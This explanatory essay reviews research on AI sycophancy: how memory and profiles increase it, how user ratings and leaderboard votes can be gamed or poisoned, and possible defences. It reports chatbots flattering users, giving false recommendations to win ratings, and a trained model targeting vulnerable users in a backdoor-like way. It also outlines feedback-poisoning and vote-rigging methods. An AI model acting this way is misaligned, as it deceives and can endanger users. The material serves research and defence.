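They often coincide, since nobody benefits from a dull or repetitive character. Meta also tracked other qualities, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between versions 2 and 8. But it also counted a rise in positive sentiment, from about 45 to 60 per cent of replies, as an improvement, and a positive reply isn't always what a user needs.

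More use isn't always a good sign either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or unwell may have turned to it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. But by Meta's engagement measures, their extra hours would have counted as an improvement.

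## Does personalisation make the problem worse?

In most of these product tests, companies compared averages over large groups of users. But a product with memory can give two people different replies from the same model, and OpenAI has said, without giving figures, that memory sometimes made flattery worse.

Personalisation could make the problem worse in two ways. A trained model may become more agreeable when its prompt describes the user, though this effect should disappear if the description is left out. Training on a user's ratings could also teach the model how to win that particular user's approval, and this effect would last. Researchers have measured the first effect in many models, mostly with invented users. The case for the second rests mainly on argument and on one set of experiments with simulated users.

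### What a profile does to a trained model

The best-controlled test of the first effect is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the Meta team that found only a weak preference for agreement in human ratings. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each meant to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim it should question. Fourteen models received the same messages after the same fixed contexts and wrote one reply each time. A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correction.

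Putting a one-paragraph profile of the right person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, an increase of roughly a third over the average of about 22 per cent without a profile. Other contexts had smaller effects. The long conversations in the table ran to 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
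|---|---|
| Profile of the right person | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with one of the invented people, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Right profile, then the science conversation | +2.42 |
| Right profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |

The science conversation didn't make models more agreeable, so a long prompt isn't enough by itself. The mismatched profile didn't make them more agreeable either, but a conversation with a different person did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this to the conversation's social content. Another possible reason is that a conversation, unlike a profile, includes earlier replies for the model to imitate, just as Meta's characters copied emojis from earlier messages. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

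The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message. A product that reinserts the profile before each question may therefore produce the stronger effect.

All 14 models became more agreeable when given the right profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile's effect was almost the same whether the stakes were high or moderate. These figures measure how sensitive models are to a clear and relevant profile. They don't measure how often the problem occurs in use, because real memories are often sparse or wrong and most real messages aren't written to invite flattery.

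*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports a much larger effect, an average degradation of 61.7 per cent on sycophancy across 13 models. The two results aren't comparable, because one of the paper's measures was how much closer a personalised reply came to the user's preferences than a general reply did, and some of that shift may be what the user needs. Meta's grader counted agreement as a fault only when it was unwarranted.

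### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person had done something wrong.

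The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
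| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, the short profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. If so, developers could reduce the effect by changing the instruction, without deleting stored information about users.

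How well the model understood a student's personality, as rated by the student, made no significant difference to how often it took the student's side. Even conversations that contained nothing about the student made three of the models 5 to 15 points more agreeable. This conflicts with the small decrease the Meta team found after a science conversation, perhaps because the studies used different models and filler text. In both studies, some of the extra agreement seems to be a general shift in behaviour that has little to do with the particular user.

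On political questions, the model did adapt to some students. The students rated how closely explanations of policies on abortion, taxes and other subjects matched their own views. Giving the model their conversation history made no difference on average. But when it had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing. A student who saw only the adapted version would have had no easy way to notice.

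### How a stored mistake comes back

Most memory systems don't keep whole conversations. They extract short statements, store them, and add some of them to later prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those statements is a misconception. They simulated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and passed them to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. A model then answered a related multiple-choice question. The researchers counted how often it switched from the correct answer, which it had given without any context, to the one the misconception suggested.

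GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7 per cent of the moral questions when it had the whole conversation in its prompt. When it had memories extracted from the same conversation, the rate was 18.1 per cent with Zep, 34.3 per cent with MemOS and 41.2 per cent with Mem0. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent.

The extracts did more damage than the full record because they tended to keep the user's argument and omit the objection to it. Suppose a user argues that he may keep a wallet he found because its owner was careless, and the assistant disagrees. If the system stores only "believes that careless owners lose their claim", the assistant starts the next conversation with the user's argument but without its own objection.

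Bensal and colleagues varied how the earlier conversation had gone. The table gives the rate of switching to the wrong answer on moral questions.

| Memory system | Assistant had supported the mistake | Assistant had pushed back | Assistant had pushed back and the user had accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 24.8% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| MemOS | 43.7% | 31.0% | 5.8% |
| Mem0 | 43.7% | 42.1% | 6.9% |

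An assistant that disagrees today can therefore make a later one less sycophantic, but only if the memory system stores the disagreement. Mem0 mostly recorded the user's statements, so the assistant's objections hardly mattered until the user repeated them. When the researchers replaced Mem0's extracts with summaries of both sides of the conversation, the sycophancy rate fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recall. They warn that their summaries could not reconcile old claims with new ones, so contradictions would build up over a long history.

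Better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two models, and every system made both models less accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to between 56 and 63 per cent. With the other model, Qwen3-8B, about 61 per cent of the errors examined in three of the systems came after the system had found the relevant memory. In those cases the model had the information it needed but still based its answer on the user's old belief or preference. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made the answers worse.

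### Agents that write their own notes

Some personal agents decide what to remember and write it into profile files or reusable instructions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 models in two such agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a doubtful claim in a first chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

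In one task, the user insisted that nobody should ever discard belongings and praised a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted this as the user's preference. Later the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, and the agent wrote instructions for the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent where it hadn't. Agents might be more likely to save claims that models would rely on anyway, which would exaggerate the difference. But among runs of the same task, saving the claim was still associated with a rise of 28.4 percentage points in how often later answers relied on it. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the note also gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact about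 them.

Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the average failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent with GPT-6-Sol. But for the latest models as a group, failure was still 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim.

Taking the claim back helped less here than in the memory tests by Bensal and colleagues. With MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, retracting the claim over two turns of conversation lowered the failure rate on questions in the same subject area from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3 per cent. Retraction may have helped more in the earlier tests because the user changed his mind before the system extracted its memories, whereas these agents had already written their notes. A user who realises a week later that she was wrong may have to find and edit the note.

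### Training on one user's ratings

None of these experiments trained a model on anyone's ratings. To train on each user's ratings separately, a developer can start with a personalised reward model. It scores reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ identifies the user, instead of the ordinary $r(x,y)$.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared several ways to build one. A developer can train a separate reward model for each person, or add a user ID to the prompt of a shared model. The method that predicted preferences best in their tests learns from individual and general preferences together, by maximising the average of

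$$\alpha\log P(y_+ \text{ beats } y_-\mid x,u)+(1-\alpha)\log P(y_+ \text{ beats } y_-\mid x,u_0).$$

Here $y_+$ is the reply that user $u$ preferred, $y_-$ is the other reply, and $u_0$ is a user the model has no information about. If $\alpha$ is 1, the model learns only user-specific scores. With a lower value, it also learns what people like in general.

Personalising the reward models reduced their performance on standard tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent. Two of the three datasets contained synthetic preferences, and the researchers didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot. The results show that a reward model can become less accurate at assessing safety as it adapts to one person, but they don't show that a chatbot would learn to exploit this.

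*One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personalisation might make the problem worse, because a reward model that learns from one person's few ratings is more likely to get that person's preferences wrong. At the rate Meta's users gave hearts, someone as active as the average student in the study by Jain and colleagues would leave one heart every five months. If her first three hearts all went to short, funny replies that took her side, a reward model trained on her ratings alone would have no evidence of whether she liked the support, the brevity or the jokes. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, which proposes a method for personalising reward models, also warns that personalised AI will learn to tell users what they most want to hear. Neither paper measured the effect.

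User-specific weights could make the problem worse. An adapter that learns only from a gameable user's ratings misses the ratings from other users that push a shared model towards candour. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to be worse with separate adapters because these allow finer personalisation than a shared model. Compact methods, such as the one by Sui and colleagues that stores eight numbers per user, leave less room for odd habits. But if the shared pool contains a direction that makes replies more flattering, changing a single number may be enough to strengthen it.

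By the same reasoning, personalisation should benefit other users. If most people like flattery, a model trained on everyone's ratings will flatter even someone who gives a thumbs-down to every compliment, whereas a model trained on her own ratings will be candid. Personalised training should therefore make the problem worse mainly for people whose ratings reward replies that harm them.

The closest to a direct test is the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model learned to harm the 2 per cent of simulated users who were gameable. It combined both effects, because the model learned the harmful tactic in training and used the notes in its prompt to tell when to apply it. The model had behaved well in the same kind of conversation before training, so the notes alone weren't enough to cause the harm. But all the users shared one set of weights, so the experiment didn't test individual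 training. A full test would randomly assign real users to shared or individual training, then check months later how the advice had turned out.

### When a profile works like a backdoor

Williams and colleagues compare their model's targeting to a backdoor and point out that users could create one themselves, on purpose or by accident. Suppose a man who gambles gives high ratings to every reply that encourages his gambling. A system that learns from his ratings and remembers who he is may encourage him to bet while giving everyone else sound advice. The trigger may be a combination of ordinary details that nobody chose, such as his job, his town and his favourite team.

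If 2 per cent of profiles trigger such behaviour, a tester needs to draw 149 at random for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and she still has to bring up gambling. When the profile is in the prompt, she can at least ask the same question with different profiles and compare the replies. If each user has a private adapter, she also has to load each adapter's weights, and finding no problem with one adapter doesn't show that the others are safe.

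### The same question under two profiles

Leaving out personal information would also do harm. Bensal and colleagues found that when simulated users had been right, memories from Mem0 and MemOS helped the model correct its answers to about 87 per cent of the moral questions it had first got wrong, and around 40 per cent of those on science and medicine. The moral figure is based on few questions, because the model seldom got them wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be cautious with memories helped most when a memory conflicted with the evidence. But the same instruction reduced its performance by 13 to 21 per cent on tasks where it should have used what it knew about the user.

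Suppose Anna and Ruth both ask, "Can I take ibuprofen every day for my sore knee?" Anna's profile describes a runner who wants blunt answers and thinks doctors are too cautious. Ruth's describes a woman who worries about her health, usually gives hearts to reassuring replies, and takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

| User | Warranted adaptation | Unwarranted adaptation |
|---|---|---|
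| Anna | Tells her in two sentences that a few days is usually fine, but that she should get medical advice before taking it daily for longer | Agrees that doctors fuss too much and leaves out the warning |
| Ruth | Begins with the warfarin, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and calmly tells her to ask her doctor or pharmacist before taking any | Tells her that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and she needn't worry |

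Ruth takes warfarin, which changes the correct answer, so a model that didn't use her profile could endanger her. Anna likes bluntness, which should change only the wording of her answer, and her opinion of doctors doesn't change what ibuprofen does to her stomach. All four replies are personalised, and training on hearts might well favour the two bad ones.

It isn't always easy to separate the facts that should change an answer from those that shouldn't. Ruth's anxiety justifies a calm tone but not leaving out the risk of bleeding. A note that someone depends too much on the chatbot would make a careful adviser more cautious, but the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to respond to such a note with harmful advice.

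## Can users game the ratings?

Ruth might notice that her hearts are making the model more and more reassuring, and start giving them to blunt replies that she dislikes but thinks she needs. She does this deliberately to get better service, not because using the model has changed her tastes. Other people rate dishonestly to change the model for everyone, and organised groups may do it to promote a product or damage a rival.

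### Rating to get better service

The evidence that people do this comes from recommender systems. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed.

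People who thought likes mattered gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent described doing something similar on platforms they use, although ChatGPT sorted the answers and its totals varied widely between runs. One participant hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk.

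Some participants may just have followed a hint. But people who were told about listening time also gave fewer likes than those who were told nothing, though the hint didn't mention likes. However, if participants were trying to steer the algorithm, the hints should have had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations, and there was no clear sign of this. Cen and colleagues suggest that these people relied on habits from other platforms.

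Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users*. About 60 per cent said they did things to influence their feed, and almost 30 per cent said they would watch different videos if the app had a private mode. The researchers also modelled a platform that observes a new user's choices, assigns her to a group and then shows her what that group likes. In the model, minority users avoid popular videos they would enjoy, so that the platform doesn't place them in the majority group, and watch more of their own group's typical content than they want. The platform then overestimates how unusual the group is, which makes it harder to recognise members who behave naturally. This happens even though the platform and its users have the same goals in the model.

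Haupt and colleagues consider likes easier to interpret than viewing, because a user can press a button without giving up a video she enjoys. But in the music experiment, the number of likes changed most clearly with what people believed about the algorithm, which suggests that likes aren't reliable either. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could get more likes because it is worse and users are working harder to correct it. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) had already criticised the usual assumption that a person's reaction depends only on what she is shown. If that assumption is false, an A/B test can favour the wrong version.

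Neither study tested chat, where people probably have less reason to rate strategically. Someone who wants shorter answers can write "be brief", which a music listener can't do. If a thumbs-up goes into training a shared model, the user also benefits little from it, and only months later. The incentive grows when a product stores each user's ratings or trains on them separately. A lawyer who wants less small talk might then give a thumbs-down to a friendly but correct answer, and the system could learn that the answer was wrong.

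### Rating to change the model for everyone

People who try to change a shared system may be trying to help others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a mathematical study from 2025, examines a recommender that explores too little to learn what a minority likes. If users in the majority deliberately give high ratings to the minority's favourites, the minority gets better recommendations and, under some conditions, nobody gets worse ones. Sighted chat users could do the same by giving a thumbs-up to replies that work well with a screen reader.

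Other users mean harm. In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that it hoped to improve continually through conversations with the public. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of the public's messages poor in quality, and 42 per cent of those poor messages rude or inappropriate. These figures describe what people wrote, so they are only a rough guide to how many people would rate maliciously.

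Malicious ratings can corrupt a model even when they are mixed with ordinary feedback, at least in the small open models tested in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025). The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the replies. Before training on the mixed feedback, the main model chose a false description of an invented animal in 5 per cent of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51 to 65 per cent, and it also wrote an insecure piece of code in 60 per cent of open-ended programming tasks. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the damage.

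The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. When ordinary ratings outnumbered them by a hundred to one, the model still chose a false piece of financial news 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent with no malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counteract the false claim because it mostly concerns other subjects. A large user base therefore offers less protection on subjects that few other people rate.

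The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly gave its usual answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the intended false answer only 16 per cent of the time. With DPO, the training method that uses pairs, the effect on two-option questions was only about 11 per cent, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They also couldn't test the safeguards that companies use. Ordinary users rate so rarely that an account with hundreds of ratings on one subject would stand out, but many accounts acting together would be harder to notice.

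### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, is an obvious target for an organised group. A high rank is good publicity, and developers also train on the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change a leading model's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added simulated votes to a record of 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds could be enough. A small change in a model's score can raise it several places if the models just above it have similar scores.

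Both teams worked offline and warned the Arena's organisers, who told the first team that they knew of no real attempts to game the ratings. In one simulation, moving a model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes but 206,000 prompts, because most comparisons didn't include that model. Limits on how often one person can use the site would therefore make such an attack much harder.

A company can also improve its rank even when every voter is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. If the versions do differ, the company will pick the one that voters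 like best, which may not be the most useful. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

They also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. The data helps developers tune models to the Arena. When the researchers raised the Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model was then better suited to the Arena, but it would not necessarily help people more elsewhere.

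Several of these researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many private versions each company can test at once, for example to three. Catching dishonest voters would not solve this problem, because the bias comes from what companies choose to publish.

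### What the defences cost

A developer can give each rater a reputation. Ju and colleagues tested this on a task in which users labelled messages as safe or unsafe. They trained a classifier on part of the data, compared its predictions with the labels in the rest, and repeated this until they had checked every label. One filter removed each label that differed from the classifier's prediction. Another also removed all labels from users whose labels differed too often. The table shows the error rate of a classifier trained on the remaining data.

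| Users who supplied the labels | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by message and user | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half reverse most of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half submit only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because people who had given one false label had usually given others. It also worked better than judging each message separately in a small test on BlenderBot 3 conversations, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) announced a plan to filter future training data this way. (Meta later chose to keep adversarial examples in the data for its heart predictor.) But against users who called subtly unsafe messages safe, both filters made the results worse than using no filter. Honest users also lose some influence. When half the users reversed most of their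 labels, only 54 per cent of the data the combined filter discarded should have been removed.

Reputation is harder to apply to thumbs and hearts than to safety ratings, because there is often a right answer about whether a message is safe but not about whether a joke deserves a heart. A filter that discounts ratings from users who disagree with its predictions would discount anyone with unusual tastes, including the minority users who already struggle to get recommendations they like.

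A developer can limit each person's influence without deciding who is honest. The simplest way is to cap how many ratings count from one account. People can get around a cap by opening several accounts, though, and requiring a login or a bot test to prevent this may deter casual raters as well as attackers. A subtler way is to change how ratings are combined, for example by using the median instead of the average. Suppose five users' preferred levels of warmth are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the average and the median are both 5. The last user could raise the average to 8 by claiming to want 23, but the median would stay at 5.

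Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to training. They first show that with an existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They then prove that complete protection is very costly. If a method never rewards anyone for misreporting, then with $k$ raters its worst-case result satisfies

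$$\frac{\text{average benefit to raters}}{\text{best possible average benefit}}\le\frac{1}{k}.$$

With 100 raters, that is 1 per cent of the best possible result. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

The paper's own method protects only approximately against gaming. It estimates what each rater wants, takes the median for each feature of a reply, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and ratings grow, provided that the model can combine features freely, for example any level of warmth with any length. The method needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, and a product whose users leave a few hearts a year doesn't have enough. The median can also be far from what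 a large minority wants. If 51 users want a warmth of 2 and 49 want 8, everyone gets 2, whereas the average would be about 5.

Outlier detection looks for suspicious ratings or rating patterns. In simulations by Min and colleagues, suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80 per cent of the gain from one crude attack. A statistical comparison with normal voting caught some other attacks, but attackers who voted more like ordinary users mostly escaped it and lost little of their gain. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for the model expected to lose. Even with the strictest setting, the most effective attacks still gained six or seven places.

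That last filter could also distort an honest ranking. Suppose one model beats another in 75 per cent of honest votes, and the filter discards any vote against a favourite whose expected win rate is above 70 per cent. The filter would discard every new vote for the weaker model, so the stronger one would appear to win every time. Even if the weaker model later improved, the filter would still discard new votes for it.

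Finally, a developer can let each user's ratings change only that user's chatbot. A troll could then spoil only his own chatbot, and a false claim about an invented animal would not spread to other people. But a thumbs-down for a wrong answer would no longer help anyone else either. People would also have more reason to rate strategically, because their ratings would determine the service they get. In the music experiment, people pressed the buttons more when they expected personal recommendations.

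The greatest cost falls on gameable users, because their chatbots would lose the candid influence of other people's ratings, as private adapters would. A developer could compromise by mixing each user's ratings with everyone else's. In the earlier invented example, gameable users favoured flattery by 70 points and the others favoured candour by 40. If a gameable user's system gives her own ratings a weight of $w$ and everyone else's a weight of $1-w$, flattery wins when

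$$0.7w>0.4(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is above about 36 per cent. A weight of 30 per cent would keep her system candid, but the other 70 per cent would still come from the common pool, along with any malicious ratings in it.

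## Can ratings be collected in a way that is harder to game?

Caps, medians and filters limit the influence of dishonest raters, but they don't help when the system has misled an honest rater. To deal with that, a company can change when it asks for a rating, what it asks, or whom it asks.

### Rating after simulated consequences

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes her guess. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making her too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the rater what would probably happen next before asking for a rating.

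In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a user has an ordinary conversation with the chatbot and then makes a decision, such as buying a television. A language model acting as a "world model" predicts the outcome, for instance that the television lacks the resolution the user needed. A rater, either a person or another model, compares two such conversations with their outcomes and picks the better one. The chatbot then learns from these choices in the usual way, through either DPO or a reward model.

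Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the chat, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ how well things go for her once she has acted. The two kinds of rating then estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

In both, $z$ affects what she decides to do. In the first, $z$ also determines $b$, her beliefs about the world, which the chatbot can change. The world model's estimate $P$ doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

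Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If a chatbot falsely recommends a set and leaves her 95 per cent sure that it is suitable, the foresight value, based on her belief, is 0.9, compared with 0 for an honest answer. If the world model is right about the set 80 per cent of the time, the lie's hindsight value, based on the model's predictions, averages −0.6, so the honest answer scores higher. This holds even if the world model is fairly inaccurate, but the lie would score higher again if the model were wrong more than half the time. A chatbot could also learn to recommend products that the world model wrongly predicts will be suitable.

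Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users choosing products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, and the user had to ask about them. The true utility of a choice was −1 if it lacked the feature the user required. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

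| Training method | When the simulated user rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction came close to the maximum even though the average user would have done better to buy nothing.

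The team then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| When raters judged in training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
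|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared these two models by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference.

This is good evidence that hindsight reduces the reward for false promises, at least when a clear fact settles whether the advice was good. Hindsight does less to discourage flattery, because the rater still sees the conversation and can enjoy it. On a test of how much answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the hindsight model scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training. People who didn't buy anything got no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a purchase could keep its rating. The booking assistant trained with a filter used a similar tactic.

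Simulated feedback also leaves out harm that comes after the simulated period. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a related method that simulates how advice could affect society and uses the projected effects as feedback. The method improved results on several safety benchmarks, but predicting effects on society is much harder than checking a television's resolution.

### Waiting for real consequences

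Using real outcomes avoids the world model's errors, but the company has to wait for them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately, and again when they open an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation.

Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, with an average gap of 44 hours.

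| Question | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |

Ratings of harmfulness rose in 15 cases and never fell. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 23 per cent of the time. High ratings also have more room to fall than to rise. About 69 per cent of the conversations concerned homework.

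The reasons for the changes are clearer in the interviews than in the averages. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another found that a recipe was confusing and made less food than expected. Neither participant could have known about these problems when the answer appeared.

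Delaying ratings gives users time to discover mistakes, which reduces the reward for false certainty. If the company contacts a random sample of users at a fixed time, the chatbot also can't time its requests to get higher ratings. But users never discover some mistakes. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users acted on false beliefs and lost money or damaged relationships, yet most of them kept those beliefs. They would probably still give high ratings later.

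Later ratings are also scarce. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session put too much weight on quick emotional relief, but acknowledges that longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

### Do people return because it helped?

Companies often use return visits as a substitute for delayed ratings. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness, but notes that less time in the product often means it worked. Rewarding return visits penalises some lies, since the traveller without a seat may not come back, but it can also reward making users dependent.

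*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their average self-assessed dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their stated motivation for using it fell and both their positive and negative attitudes to it weakened. Most people were still near the bottom of the scale, but the result shows that people can become more dependent on AI while growing less enthusiastic about it. A retention measure would count all of their return visits as approval.

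*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a correlation of 0.15 between how positive software developers' prompts were and whether they came back in the following weeks. Positivity therefore accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in whether they returned. People who need a tool for work may keep using it even if it annoys them.

Conversation length is also poor evidence that users benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. Still, a model trained to prolong conversations could learn to produce more of them.

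### What people choose and what they value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why users' behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants to make them happy. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope somebody will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side that takes whatever comes next and a reflective side that weighs whether to go on. They had media feeds in mind, but the model also fits a chat. After each reply, the reflective side still has a reason to continue with probability $q$, and the impulsive side continues regardless with probability $p$. A reply she still has a use for is worth $v$ on average, and the time each reply takes is worth $W$ to her elsewhere. The expected number of replies $T$ and her expected net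 benefit $S$ are

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The second term in each equation covers the replies she reads after she would have preferred to stop. If $S$ is below zero, she stays away altogether. With $v=3$ and $W=1$:

| Reason to continue ($q$) | Impulse to continue ($p$) | Average replies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
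| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 (she quits) |

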